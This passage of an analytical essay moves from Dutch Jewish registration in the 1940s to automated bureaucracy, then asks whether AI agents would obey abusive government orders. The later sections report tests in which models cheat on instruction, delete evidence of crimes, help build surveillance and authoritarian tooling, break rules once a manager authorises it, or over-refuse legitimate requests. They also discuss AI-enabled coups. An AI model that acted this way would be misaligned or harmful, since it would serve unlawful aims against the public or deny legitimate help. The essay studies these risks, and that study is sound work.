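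Croes's figures do not fit that explanation well. Croes and Peter Tammes compared wartime registration lists, covering 126,619 Jews in 306 municipalities, with a memorial book of the dead. Nationally, German and Dutch Jews survived at about the same rate. Jews of other nationalities survived at a higher rate, but everyone on these lists had registered, so avoiding registration cannot explain the difference. The lists do not cover people who never registered, though there seem to have been very few.

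The survival rate among Jews was 12% in the northern town of Winschoten, 25% in Amsterdam, 46% in the city of Utrecht and 67% in nearby Zeist. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so registration cannot explain these differences. Croes concludes that it cannot explain the low national rate either.

That second conclusion goes too far, because a cause that is the same everywhere can raise the death rate in every town without creating any difference between towns. If the register had added 20 percentage points to the death rate in both Winschoten and Zeist, the gap between them would be the same. Only a comparison with a similar country that kept poor records could detect such an effect. Belgium comes closest, because its registration of Jews was less systematic, but it differed from the Netherlands in several other ways. Croes's figures do establish that death rates also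 depended heavily on factors other than registration.

In *The Netherlands*, Griffioen and Zeller emphasise German police control, deception and the late growth of hiding networks, and do not put registration among their main causes. The table combines figures from that essay and their longer comparison for EHRI.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Jews killed | about 74% | about 38% | about 25% |
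| Occupation regime | Civilian, under Nazi Party and SS influence | Military | Military in the north until late 1942, with a French government at Vichy |
| German police | about 4,700 | about 1,800 | about 7,400 |
| Share of victims taken with the help of the regular national police | 24% | 17% | at least 61%, including deaths in French camps |
| Growth of organised hiding networks | From about May 1943 | From autumn 1942 | From autumn 1942 |

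The type of regime cannot be the whole explanation, because Norway, like the Netherlands, had a civilian regime but lost a much smaller share of its Jews. Timing probably mattered more. In Belgium, violent raids in August and September 1942 drove many Jews into hiding, and a labour draft that October pushed other Belgians to organise networks that could shelter them. The Dutch equivalent came about eight months later.

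Meanwhile, the German police in the Netherlands encouraged people to stay where they were. They issued temporary exemptions from deportation, which covered 46,000 people at the peak in December 1942, and then gradually withdrew them. *The Auschwitz reservation* (2017) used 164 wartime diaries to show that Dutch Jews and non-Jews alike misjudged how dangerous deportation was compared with hiding. A register helps police find people only while they live at the address it lists, so this deception kept the Dutch records useful for longer.

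Once people went into hiding, the police needed methods other than the register to find them. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding and that the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller put the share caught in the Netherlands nearer a third, because the count of 12,000 includes people whom the Germans punished for other offences. On either estimate, the hunters caught thousands of people whom they could not have found with a register alone. A group of 54 Dutch Nazis in Amsterdam was paid for catching about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding.

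Local policing also affected survival. In Croes's analysis of the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents, fewer Jews survived where more of the police were pro-German, but a pro-German mayor made no significant difference. In Utrecht province, where 51% survived, a branch of the city's detective force did most of the hunting. The detectives started late, worked under loose supervision and let many Jews go, sometimes for bribes. Their discretion saved people who were on the same kind of register as everyone else.

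Griffioen and Zeller attribute about a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium to the police. Regular Dutch police arrested almost 19% of the country's Jews, while Belgian police helped arrest 7% of Belgium's, a difference of 12 points out of roughly 35. This estimate assumes that nobody else would have made those arrests. The Germans had already replaced reluctant Dutch officers with Nazi units, so the effect of regular police cooperation was probably smaller.

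France had the highest share of arrests by its own police and the lowest death rate. Vichy passed its own anti-Jewish laws, and in July 1942 it agreed to arrest foreign and stateless Jews for the Germans. In September, after protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States, Pétain and his prime minister, Pierre Laval, suspended the mass arrests. The Germans had 30 deportation trains ready for October and could not use any of them. They had about 7,400 police in France and no substitute for the 100,000 French police. Vichy's consent was a chokepoint, a step that the Germans could not avoid and that a few people controlled. Those people were not sympathetic to Jews, but the Germans could not easily replace them.

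After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson note that the authorities have also deliberately kept the register decentralised. These measures would slow a government that wanted to find a religious minority, but they would not have prevented the registration of 1941, when the occupiers asked people about their grandparents and almost everyone answered.

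## Where does discretion go when software handles the cases?

Police and clerks in the 1940s used registers to find people, but someone still had to decide what to do about each entry. After the war, governments gradually gave such decisions to computers, starting with work that applies the same rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two Dutch public services. They concluded that software designers had replaced caseworkers as the officials whose choices shape a policy in practice.

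### Student grants and speeding fines

Lipsky described street-level bureaucracies, in which officials meet the public and judge each case. In what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but their software narrows their choices, sometimes to accepting or rejecting what it proposes. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the agency, or deal with questions and complaints.

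Dutch student grants went through all three stages. The education ministry originally regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right, and its officials had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could also pay for an education.

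Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required a standard assessment and standard information from the student. Automating one step therefore pushed the agency to formalise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, the officials formally responsible for a decision did little more than press a button to accept the computer's answer. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the grant officers. An official looked at an application only if the student objected. From about 1996, the agency began to link its system to tax and municipal records and to let students enter their own data, so it needed fewer clerks too.

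Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could choose between a warning and a ticket. If the driver did not pay, a prosecutor reviewed the case and could lower or drop the fine, and then a judge decided. The Netherlands then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and created a central collection agency. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff loaded the data, and the agency's computers issued the fines without anyone assessing the circumstances. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, though at first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

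These changes removed favouritism as well as mercy. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions in comparable agencies were legally much sounder when software fully supported them. Students also gain something when their grants no longer depend on an individual official's discretion.

### What the designers decide

Laws rarely settle every detail that a program needs, so designers, lawyers and policy staff have to define vague terms and decide which records to link. Their choices become part of the system's configuration, meaning the settings, rules, thresholds and instructions that determine what it does. These people can also get the law wrong, as when the designers of the student grants system translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

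Each of these choices affects many more people than a caseworker's does. Suppose that 10,000 people on the disability benefit described earlier have no recorded date of return from abroad, and that the caseworkers handling 30% of the files treat the missing date as proof of absence. About 3,000 people lose their benefit, depending on which caseworker handled their file. If a designer writes the rule instead, either all 10,000 lose it or none do.

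A software designer who reads a rule generously can protect more people than any caseworker could. But a minister can find that choice, ask who made it and have it changed, whereas no minister could inspect the habits of several thousand caseworkers. Software moves discretion from many people the executive cannot watch to a few it can, which eases the principal-agent problem.

Operating staff, rather than a central technical team, sometimes design the software. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes staff at the US Defense Logistics Agency who build software bots to take over their own repetitive tasks. This lets people who know the work keep some control of it, although each bot still fixes a choice for all later cases.

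Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to what they called "decision-making factories", large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of individual cases. The change comes more easily where the law has an if-then form than where it lists interests for an official to weigh. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would follow. The form of the law matters less with AI agents, because a language model can weigh interests described in ordinary prose, which a decision tree cannot do.

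Bovens and Zouridis found that Dutch politicians approved the laws and budgets behind the transformation but never explicitly debated whether it was desirable. Each step looked like an improvement in administration.

### Do front-line staff keep any discretion?

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed the limited research on this question and found two competing positions. The "curtailment thesis" is that technology reduces or eliminates front-line discretion, and the "enablement thesis" is that it gives front-line workers new resources for action. Buffat concluded that the effect depends on the setting and on how an agency introduces the technology.

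Enablement is plausible because a computer bases its decision on the facts it receives. A caseworker may still choose whether to record a trip as a holiday or as medical treatment, whether to mark a case as exceptional, and whether to tell a claimant which document would change the result.

*Serving Clients When the Server Crashes* (2015), a qualitative study, examined how front-line workers coped with the difficulties of online government under the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. The workers, who included "navigators" helping people sign up for insurance, mostly responded by doing more for their clients. They bent rules, worked overtime and helped one another, and were less inclined to ration their help or use procedure to avoid helping. Here discretion made an automated policy work better. The study supports the claim that discretion survives in the work around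 software, but it offers little evidence that staff could use it to delay a policy they opposed.

Officials may also stop using the discretion they formally keep. Groothuis and Svensson found that most errors arose where software gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. Such overreliance is also a problem for laws that require human review.

The two positions fit different stages of automation. The enablement position applies only where an official enters the facts or speaks to the claimant, as in a screen-level bureaucracy. Once the data come straight from tax records or a roadside camera, no official can describe the case favourably. Even where staff enter the facts, the software can record who changed what, and an official whose claimants qualify unusually often will stand out.

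### Which acts still need people?

Software can complete an official act on its own if the act consists of changing a record, moving money or sending a message. It cannot by itself hold someone in a cell, check whether a nursing home is clean, or wash a patient.

| Area | What software can complete | What still needs people on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Stopping a payment, recording a debt, sending the notice | Home visits and personal care |
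| Grants | Ending an award and blocking further withdrawals | Closing a clinic or laboratory that the grant supported |
| Traffic | Detecting an offence, issuing the fine, sending reminders | Stopping a dangerous driver, seizing a car |
| Immigration | Cancelling a status and notifying the person | Arrest, detention and removal |
| Safety rules | Choosing sites to inspect, suspending a licence | Carrying out the inspection |

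Tasks that still require people keep much of the old slack. An officer at the door can report that nobody is home, and an inspector can give a factory another week to comply. In the autumn of 1942, the German occupiers of France had card files and trains, but they could not continue the mass arrests of Jews without the French police.

But governments can sometimes replace a physical act with a digital one. The Dutch authorities no longer needed an officer to stop a speeding car once a camera could identify its owner. A government that lacks the police to remove a group of people could cancel their residence status, permission to work and benefits. Employers and landlords who check official records would then enforce much of the policy, many without knowing why the record had changed. Needing people on the spot therefore gives the most protection when the government has no digital way to get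 the same result.

### How much had governments automated by late 2026?

The most detailed public count comes from the United States, where civilian federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec reports a 105% increase over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. Some of the growth is only a change in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the agency's spokeswoman attributed the rise to new reporting requirements and the inclusion of research projects.

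Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not reached deployment. Agencies had already retired about 9% of the total, which leaves roughly a third in operation. Common uses include summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots, which mostly assist officials and leave the decision to them.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact, meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these. The definition is narrow. Agencies decided that another 110 uses, presumed high-impact under the rules, were not, and many said this was because AI was not the principal basis for the decision. By that reasoning, the Dutch grants computer of the early 1980s might not have counted as high-impact either, because an official still pressed the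 button.

The inventory also excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report many uses of commercial products together instead of one by one. Readers can learn little from a count of AI about ordinary rule-based software, which can also stop a payment or issue a fine. The count of 3,611 uses is therefore a poor measure of how many official acts happen without a person.

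Even a tool that only assists officials can extend a president's reach. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, uses AI to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Without it, many officials would have to read the files, and some might not flag a borderline case. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the budget office, has suggested using AI to check policy documents so that agencies act in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

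The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages supplies for the US armed forces, is further along in execution. In September, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) cited its chief information officer as saying that nearly 200 agentic AI bots were already running there autonomously. That number does not measure how much the bots decide. The agency had already launched 82 bots by 2020, according to i360Gov's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*, and those followed fixed steps to automate repetitive tasks. ExecutiveGov's *DLA uses bots to automate processes* later counted more than 120, with about 40 more in development each year. At that rate the agency would have passed 200 within about two years even without AI agents.

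The agency also processes about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). These orders are a form of execution, but the agency's technology chief, Adarryl Roberts, said it had concentrated its investment on deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Few officials would have a moral objection to ordering spare parts, so the agency's experience is better evidence of how automation affects capacity than of how it removes officials' resistance.

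Staff cuts are pushing some offices from using AI to assist staff towards letting it carry out the work. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access and continuous monitoring of the networks. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection defended human involvement at the same event. However, Brookings suggests that linking AI to job losses through DOGE could make officials more hesitant to adopt it.

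The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government promised to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers and senior officials partly on how quickly they make the change, which gives them a reason not to object.

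By September the government had surveyed services and set priorities in the plan's first phase, and it was to start using agents in the second (TAG 91.1, *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*). In late November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared technical platform, and the government announced its first 17 partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). A public AI assistant was due in March 2027. The emirate of Dubai had a separate programme, which in October was setting out to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026). More than seven months into its two years, the national plan had a target, a platform and partners, but there was no published evidence that agents were running anything close to half of the government.

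### Do old code, bad data and vendors create new delays?

Automated government may keep some slack by accident, because large computer systems are hard to change. Brookings lists outdated infrastructure and data problems among the obstacles to federal AI. Will reports data bottlenecks at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. The Dutch grants agency ran different schemes on separate computer systems, and some students appeared in several at once. The agency had to redesign the whole arrangement about ten years after the 1986 law.

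These delays can give a court or a newspaper time to notice a new policy, but they occur mainly while engineers are building a system. Once the system works, changing a value it already uses, such as the limit on time abroad in the disability benefit example, may take minutes. Adding an exception for people who travel to a parent's funeral is harder, because no database records the reason for a trip. Engineers would have to add a field, and someone would have to collect and check the evidence.

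Old code can therefore delay an order with exceptions more than a simple one. Caseworkers could make an exception for the funeral on the day they heard about it, but in an automated system the exception may have to wait for the next software release while the basic rule goes on stopping payments. Old code can also delay a later government that wants to restore a safeguard.

Poor data may not cause delay either, because an agency can act on them and leave the public to deal with the mistakes. The Paris police acted on inaccurate lists in 1942. The Defense Logistics Agency (2026) reported that Roberts, in a February 2026 talk, told his audience "Don't wait for perfect" and said officials were already making decisions on imperfect data. That may be sensible advice for forecasting demand for spare parts, but if a benefits office follows it, people whose records are wrong lose their money and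 have to dispute the decision afterwards.

Dependence on vendors is a more promising source of delay, because it involves an outside organisation that might refuse. Contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which Brookings had details. An agency that cannot change its own software has to ask the supplier, and perhaps pay for a new contract. Suppliers can also limit what a government does with their products. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. GovExec reports that the Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software, which appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory. Replacing a supplier slows a government down, but the government can then choose one that sets fewer conditions.

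## Would AI agents carry out orders that officials would resist?

Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent can decline an order, so a government that replaced officials with agents might keep some resistance to bad orders.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that, by default, AI agents would carry out orders that officials would resist. In its account, US law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also have political, moral and social commitments, which can lead them to resist an order that is legal but repugnant. An AI agent has no job to lose, cannot go to prison, and has no commitments except those that its training and instructions give it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers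 will optimise government AI agents for obedience to their superiors and ultimately to the president.

The same argument has been made about leaks. The My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because soldiers and officials spoke up. Developers will have to build government agents to keep secrets, so officials may give agents their most controversial work.

A later government can still prosecute the person who instructed an AI agent, so some fear of prosecution remains. But far fewer people have reason to fear it when agents do the work, and they are likely to be the ones who wanted the order carried out.

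### Changing the whole workforce at once

A new leader normally inherits officials whom earlier governments hired. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, wrote that the number and continuity of these officials "act as ballast that resists institutional change." Replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, but replacing an AI model or rewriting its instructions is simple. They warned that "a single prompt change" could let a leader redirect a welfare programme to favour one group over another.

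The argument applies even to agents that scrupulously obey the law, because they could still all switch from a generous reading of it to a harsh one overnight. Schneier and Sanders accept that this could also help a new government quickly do what its voters chose.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the argument to an illegal seizure of power. Until now, anyone attempting one has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and has risked too many of them refusing. If AI systems could do that work and were loyal to one leader, he or she would no longer need human supporters. Carrying out an order to stop payments or cancel residence permits would require much less capable AI than this scenario, in which AI has to replace armed forces as well as clerks.

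### A model of the president's preferences

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture from October 2025, describes how AI could strengthen a president's control even over the officials who remain. The title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive authority belongs to the president and that the president must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, argues that the main limit on this control has been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. In 1952 President Truman predicted that "nothing will happen" when his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, gave orders from the Oval Office.

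Rozenshtein's proposed mechanism is a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it to check whether they matched the president's priorities. A president has time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic food labelling. White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model.

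In a conversation recorded in December 2025 and published in Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein called this model an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. The oracle would add a clearance point, but it would block only policies the president is likely to oppose. In individual cases, which make up most of the government's work by volume, software could make the decision itself. Rozenshtein's example is a model that scores every asylum application, with each president setting the minimum score an applicant needs.

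Full enforcement could also make existing laws harsher. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set severe penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor violations. If software identified and opened a case against everyone who had overstayed a visa, the total punishment would exceed what Congress intended.

Goldsmith, also a law professor, objected that a president's preferences may be too unstable to model. President Trump had said he would not have wanted the second of two strikes on a boat in the US campaign off Venezuela, and Goldsmith doubted that a model trained on Trump's past statements could have made that decision reliably. Rozenshtein replied that the model would help most with obscure decisions, which no political appointee is watching, and least with prominent ones like this. Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents learn from officials who bring them new facts.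 Rozenshtein left open whether AI could replace that deliberation.

His main reply was that the model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than officials do now, even if imperfectly. That is a reasonable test of whether presidents would gain control, but it leaves out the public's interest, because a model could pass it while following the law less closely than officials do.

Goldsmith also doubted whether the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that the complete version might take much longer, but said that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal. The first attempts were modest. In 2025 DOGE asked federal employees to email descriptions of their work that week and set up an AI model to assess the answers, though Rozenshtein did not know how far this effort got. In September 2025 Schneier on Security's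 *AI in Government*, also written with Sanders, found few examples of successful automation by DOGE.

### Humans and language models told to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of human and machine obedience. In its task, a person sees ten die rolls in private, reports each result and earns one US cent per point reported, so reporting a six every time earns the maximum, whatever the die showed.

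The researchers asked 390 participants to write reporting instructions, once for a human agent and once for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. The machine agents were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Humans and machines nearly always complied when told to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, although it cost them money.

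In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income on a tax return, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. The models complied less often than in the die-roll task, but still carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. In the die-roll task, the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, and the gap remained, so differences in wording do not explain it.

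Köbis and colleagues then tested three safeguards: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting in the specific task is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. Most combinations reduced cheating. The ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the specific reminder had no significant effect when placed in the system prompt. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually refused to cheat under all six combinations, but the safeguards were less effective on the newer models.

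The most effective safeguard would require a government to foresee the abuse, describe it precisely and include in every order a ban that the person giving the order could not remove. An official with a conscience, by contrast, can object to an abuse that nobody foresaw.

The way people give instructions also affected how much cheating they asked for. In two further experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them benefit from cheating without spelling it out. Similarly, a minister could tell an agent to minimise spending on claimants who travel, and later deny having asked it to deprive anyone of money unlawfully. Vague instructions to an agent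 would then give superiors the deniability that officials rely on when they resist covertly.

These experiments used small sums, models from 2023 and 2024, and online participants who had no careers at stake and no superiors to face. The study shows that models can be much more compliant than people given the same instructions, but its percentages do not predict how often officials would refuse.

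### Do newer models refuse?

Newer models vary widely in whether they obey such orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents in a fictional company whose chief executive told them to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime. Each model went through the scenario ten times.

| Model | Runs out of ten in which it followed the illegal instruction |
|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 | 10 |
| Z.ai GLM 4.7 | 10 |
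| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities, so not every model on the market can be expected to keep quiet. A government would probably have its agents built not to blow the whistle, however. A chief executive who wanted the evidence deleted could also choose Nova 2, and repeating the request a few times would probably be enough to get Grok-4 to delete it.

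Models are also good at recognising some plainly illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of eight models on 322 prompts requesting help with violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the time. The paper warns that these refusals are fragile and may not persist over long exchanges or when a model acts with more autonomy.

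The test closest to government work is *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), by the political scientist Andrew Hall. It gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian rulers, at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, where the requests were explicit, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Other language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human judgments.

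Developers can improve these results. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reported that Anthropic had begun to train and test its models on his scenarios, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors. Training on a test makes the score a poorer guide to new situations, so Hall wants to keep further scenarios secret. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, described a later run of 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

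### Orders that look like routine work

At the hardest level of Hall's test, the request was a harmless-looking programming task, and only the surrounding code revealed an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time, including those that had resisted every direct request. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of social credit scores, which rate citizens' behaviour, without questioning what the database was for. In one of the very rare refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents.

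Some abusive requests need no disguise because they are technical. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, including designing infrastructure and writing monitoring code. A request for a system that can recognise faces in 500 live camera feeds does not sound malicious, and could come from an airport or a secret police force.

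An agent can also break the law while carrying out an ordinary request, without anyone intending it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on harmless-sounding tasks that they could complete either lawfully or unlawfully under European rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

Large organisations already divide up their work, so a government would rarely need to disguise an order on purpose. In the disability benefit example, one agent might match passport numbers to claims, another might calculate days abroad and a third might send letters. None of these tasks looks unlawful, even if the minister chose the rule to punish an ethnic minority whose members often visit relatives overseas.

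People also miss the purpose of work when it is divided among them. Dutch municipal clerks in 1941 copied details from registration forms onto cards, a task much like the rest of their job. But officials talk to colleagues, read newspapers and meet the people affected, so some may eventually work out what purpose their tasks serve. An agent sees only what its instructions and access allow. Hall argues that developers should train models to notice the purpose of the systems they work on. Better awareness would help, but whoever divides the work can also decide how much each agent sees.

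### Whose rules does a model follow?

A model that reliably refuses some orders may still protect the wrong people, because developers decide through training what it will decline, and governments can put pressure on developers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use AI safety methods for censorship, cites China's 2023 rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". It also warns that companies can use the same methods to promote their own political views.

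Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They found that models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse a political request set in China than the same request set in a foreign or fictional country. These models were also more likely to resist requests to organise people than requests to express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. A model like this could refuse to help citizens hold a rally but still carry out an order to cancel their benefits.

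Politically selective refusals also appear in tests of propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright et al., 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight providers would help authoritarian states influence public opinion abroad, and most did so at least some of the time. All but one of the Chinese-developed models were far less likely to write up factual claims critical of China than comparable harmless claims, with compliance rates 55 to 78 percentage points lower.

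Whoever deploys a model can also change its behaviour without retraining it. *AuAu* (2026), another test of 17 models, found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened authoritarian tendencies in all but two of them. In a government system, the people who control the configuration would write that prompt.

A manager's approval can be enough to get AI agents to break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents would follow a rule when breaking it carried fines of various sizes. Compliance collapsed when the instructions included a manager's authorisation, and a board policy on costs had the same effect. This is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues fear, because the agents gave more weight to a superior's permission than to the rule.

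Some models defer too much to rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people evade rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused in 75.4% of 14,650 cases, often even when they recognised the problem with the rule. An official who wanted help avoiding a cruel regulation might therefore be refused, while another AI agent enforced it without difficulty.

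Refusal by AI agents also raises a democratic objection. Hall writes that many people do not want private companies to dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe legitimate administration or repression, and a model often cannot distinguish the two. Career officials who resist orders face a similar objection, but they work for the state and answer to its laws and managers.

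### Do errors and drift protect the public?

Language models make mistakes, which might seem to limit a leader's control. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested models on explanations of Romanian bills. It concludes that a model has no interests of its own in the relevant sense but still departs from what its user wants because of how developers build it. False statements are most likely to go uncorrected when the user is too busy to verify them and the person checking the work lacks expertise.

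An AI agent's errors protect people poorly from a harmful order. An official who opposes cutting benefits for claimants who go abroad may hold back the cases where the cut would do most harm, whereas a faulty agent may miss one claimant who has been abroad for months and stop payments to another who never left. Errors slow an order only if the government has to hire people to check the agent's work or decides not to use the agent.

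Agents may also drift from their instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Grok and DeepSeek models often ignored a rule unless it was worded as a firm command, while GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 followed it whether the wording was "must" or "should". A leader concerned about drift can therefore word orders more strictly or switch models, and neither remedy works as easily with a reluctant official.

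### Many officials obey anyway

Automation removes a check only if officials would have resisted. French railway workers never sabotaged a deportation train, so the victims would have been no worse off in that respect if obedient machines had replaced the workers.

Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s are the best-known evidence of human obedience. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited 40 men and told them they were helping with someone else's experiment. Each man had to operate a panel of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, that seemed to shock another person. The experimenter had four scripted prompts for men who wanted to stop, including "The experiment requires that you continue."

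*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) summarizes Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 65% of the men went all the way to 450 volts, though no one received a real shock. Köbis and colleagues found a much lower rate of obedience among human agents told to cheat. Milgram's volunteers had an authority figure in the room, whereas the human agents in the newer study received written instructions.

Changes in the setup had large effects. Obedience fell to about 20% when the experimenter left the room, to about 10% when two actors posing as participants refused to go on, and to almost zero when two experimenters disagreed. The laboratory was artificial, and some psychologists think the volunteers obeyed because they believed in the research. Still, if people are much more willing to refuse after seeing others refuse, replacing most of an office's staff with AI agents could make the remaining officials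 more obedient too, because they would see fewer colleagues refuse.

When AI agents replace officials, the public loses little protection against orders that nearly every official would have followed, and much more against orders that many would have resisted. The public may even gain protection against a few blatantly abusive orders. A model that refuses every direct request to persecute dissidents is a more reliable safeguard than an office in which most people do as they are told, as long as the government cannot replace the model.

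### What the argument assumes

The obedience argument assumes that agents can do the work with few people supervising them. If an agency needs hundreds of staff to correct its agents' mistakes, those staff can still object or talk to a journalist. Agents need much less capability to change payments and permits than to command an army, so this assumption will hold for routine administration long before it holds for a coup.

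It also assumes that agents obey whoever is at the top, even when the orders are unlawful. In the 2026 tests, some models refused orders that others carried out, which shows that obedience is a choice made in training and configuration. Some legal scholars propose "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful orders. Even if that worked, it would replace only part of the resistance officials provide, because they can also object on grounds of conscience to a cruel order that is legal.

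Finally, the argument assumes that a few people can change the agents or their instructions. This assumption matters most, because anyone with that power can also remove an agent's willingness to refuse. Hall concedes that a powerful official or the head of an AI company can always bypass a model's safeguards, and concludes that limits on such people must come from outside the model. If several independent bodies had to agree to any change of model or instructions, much of the old delay would return, even if the agents never refused anything. The amount of protection left therefore depends on the technical staff who run the system, the officials who buy it and share data with it, and the company that supplies it.

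## Can courts stop an automated action in time?

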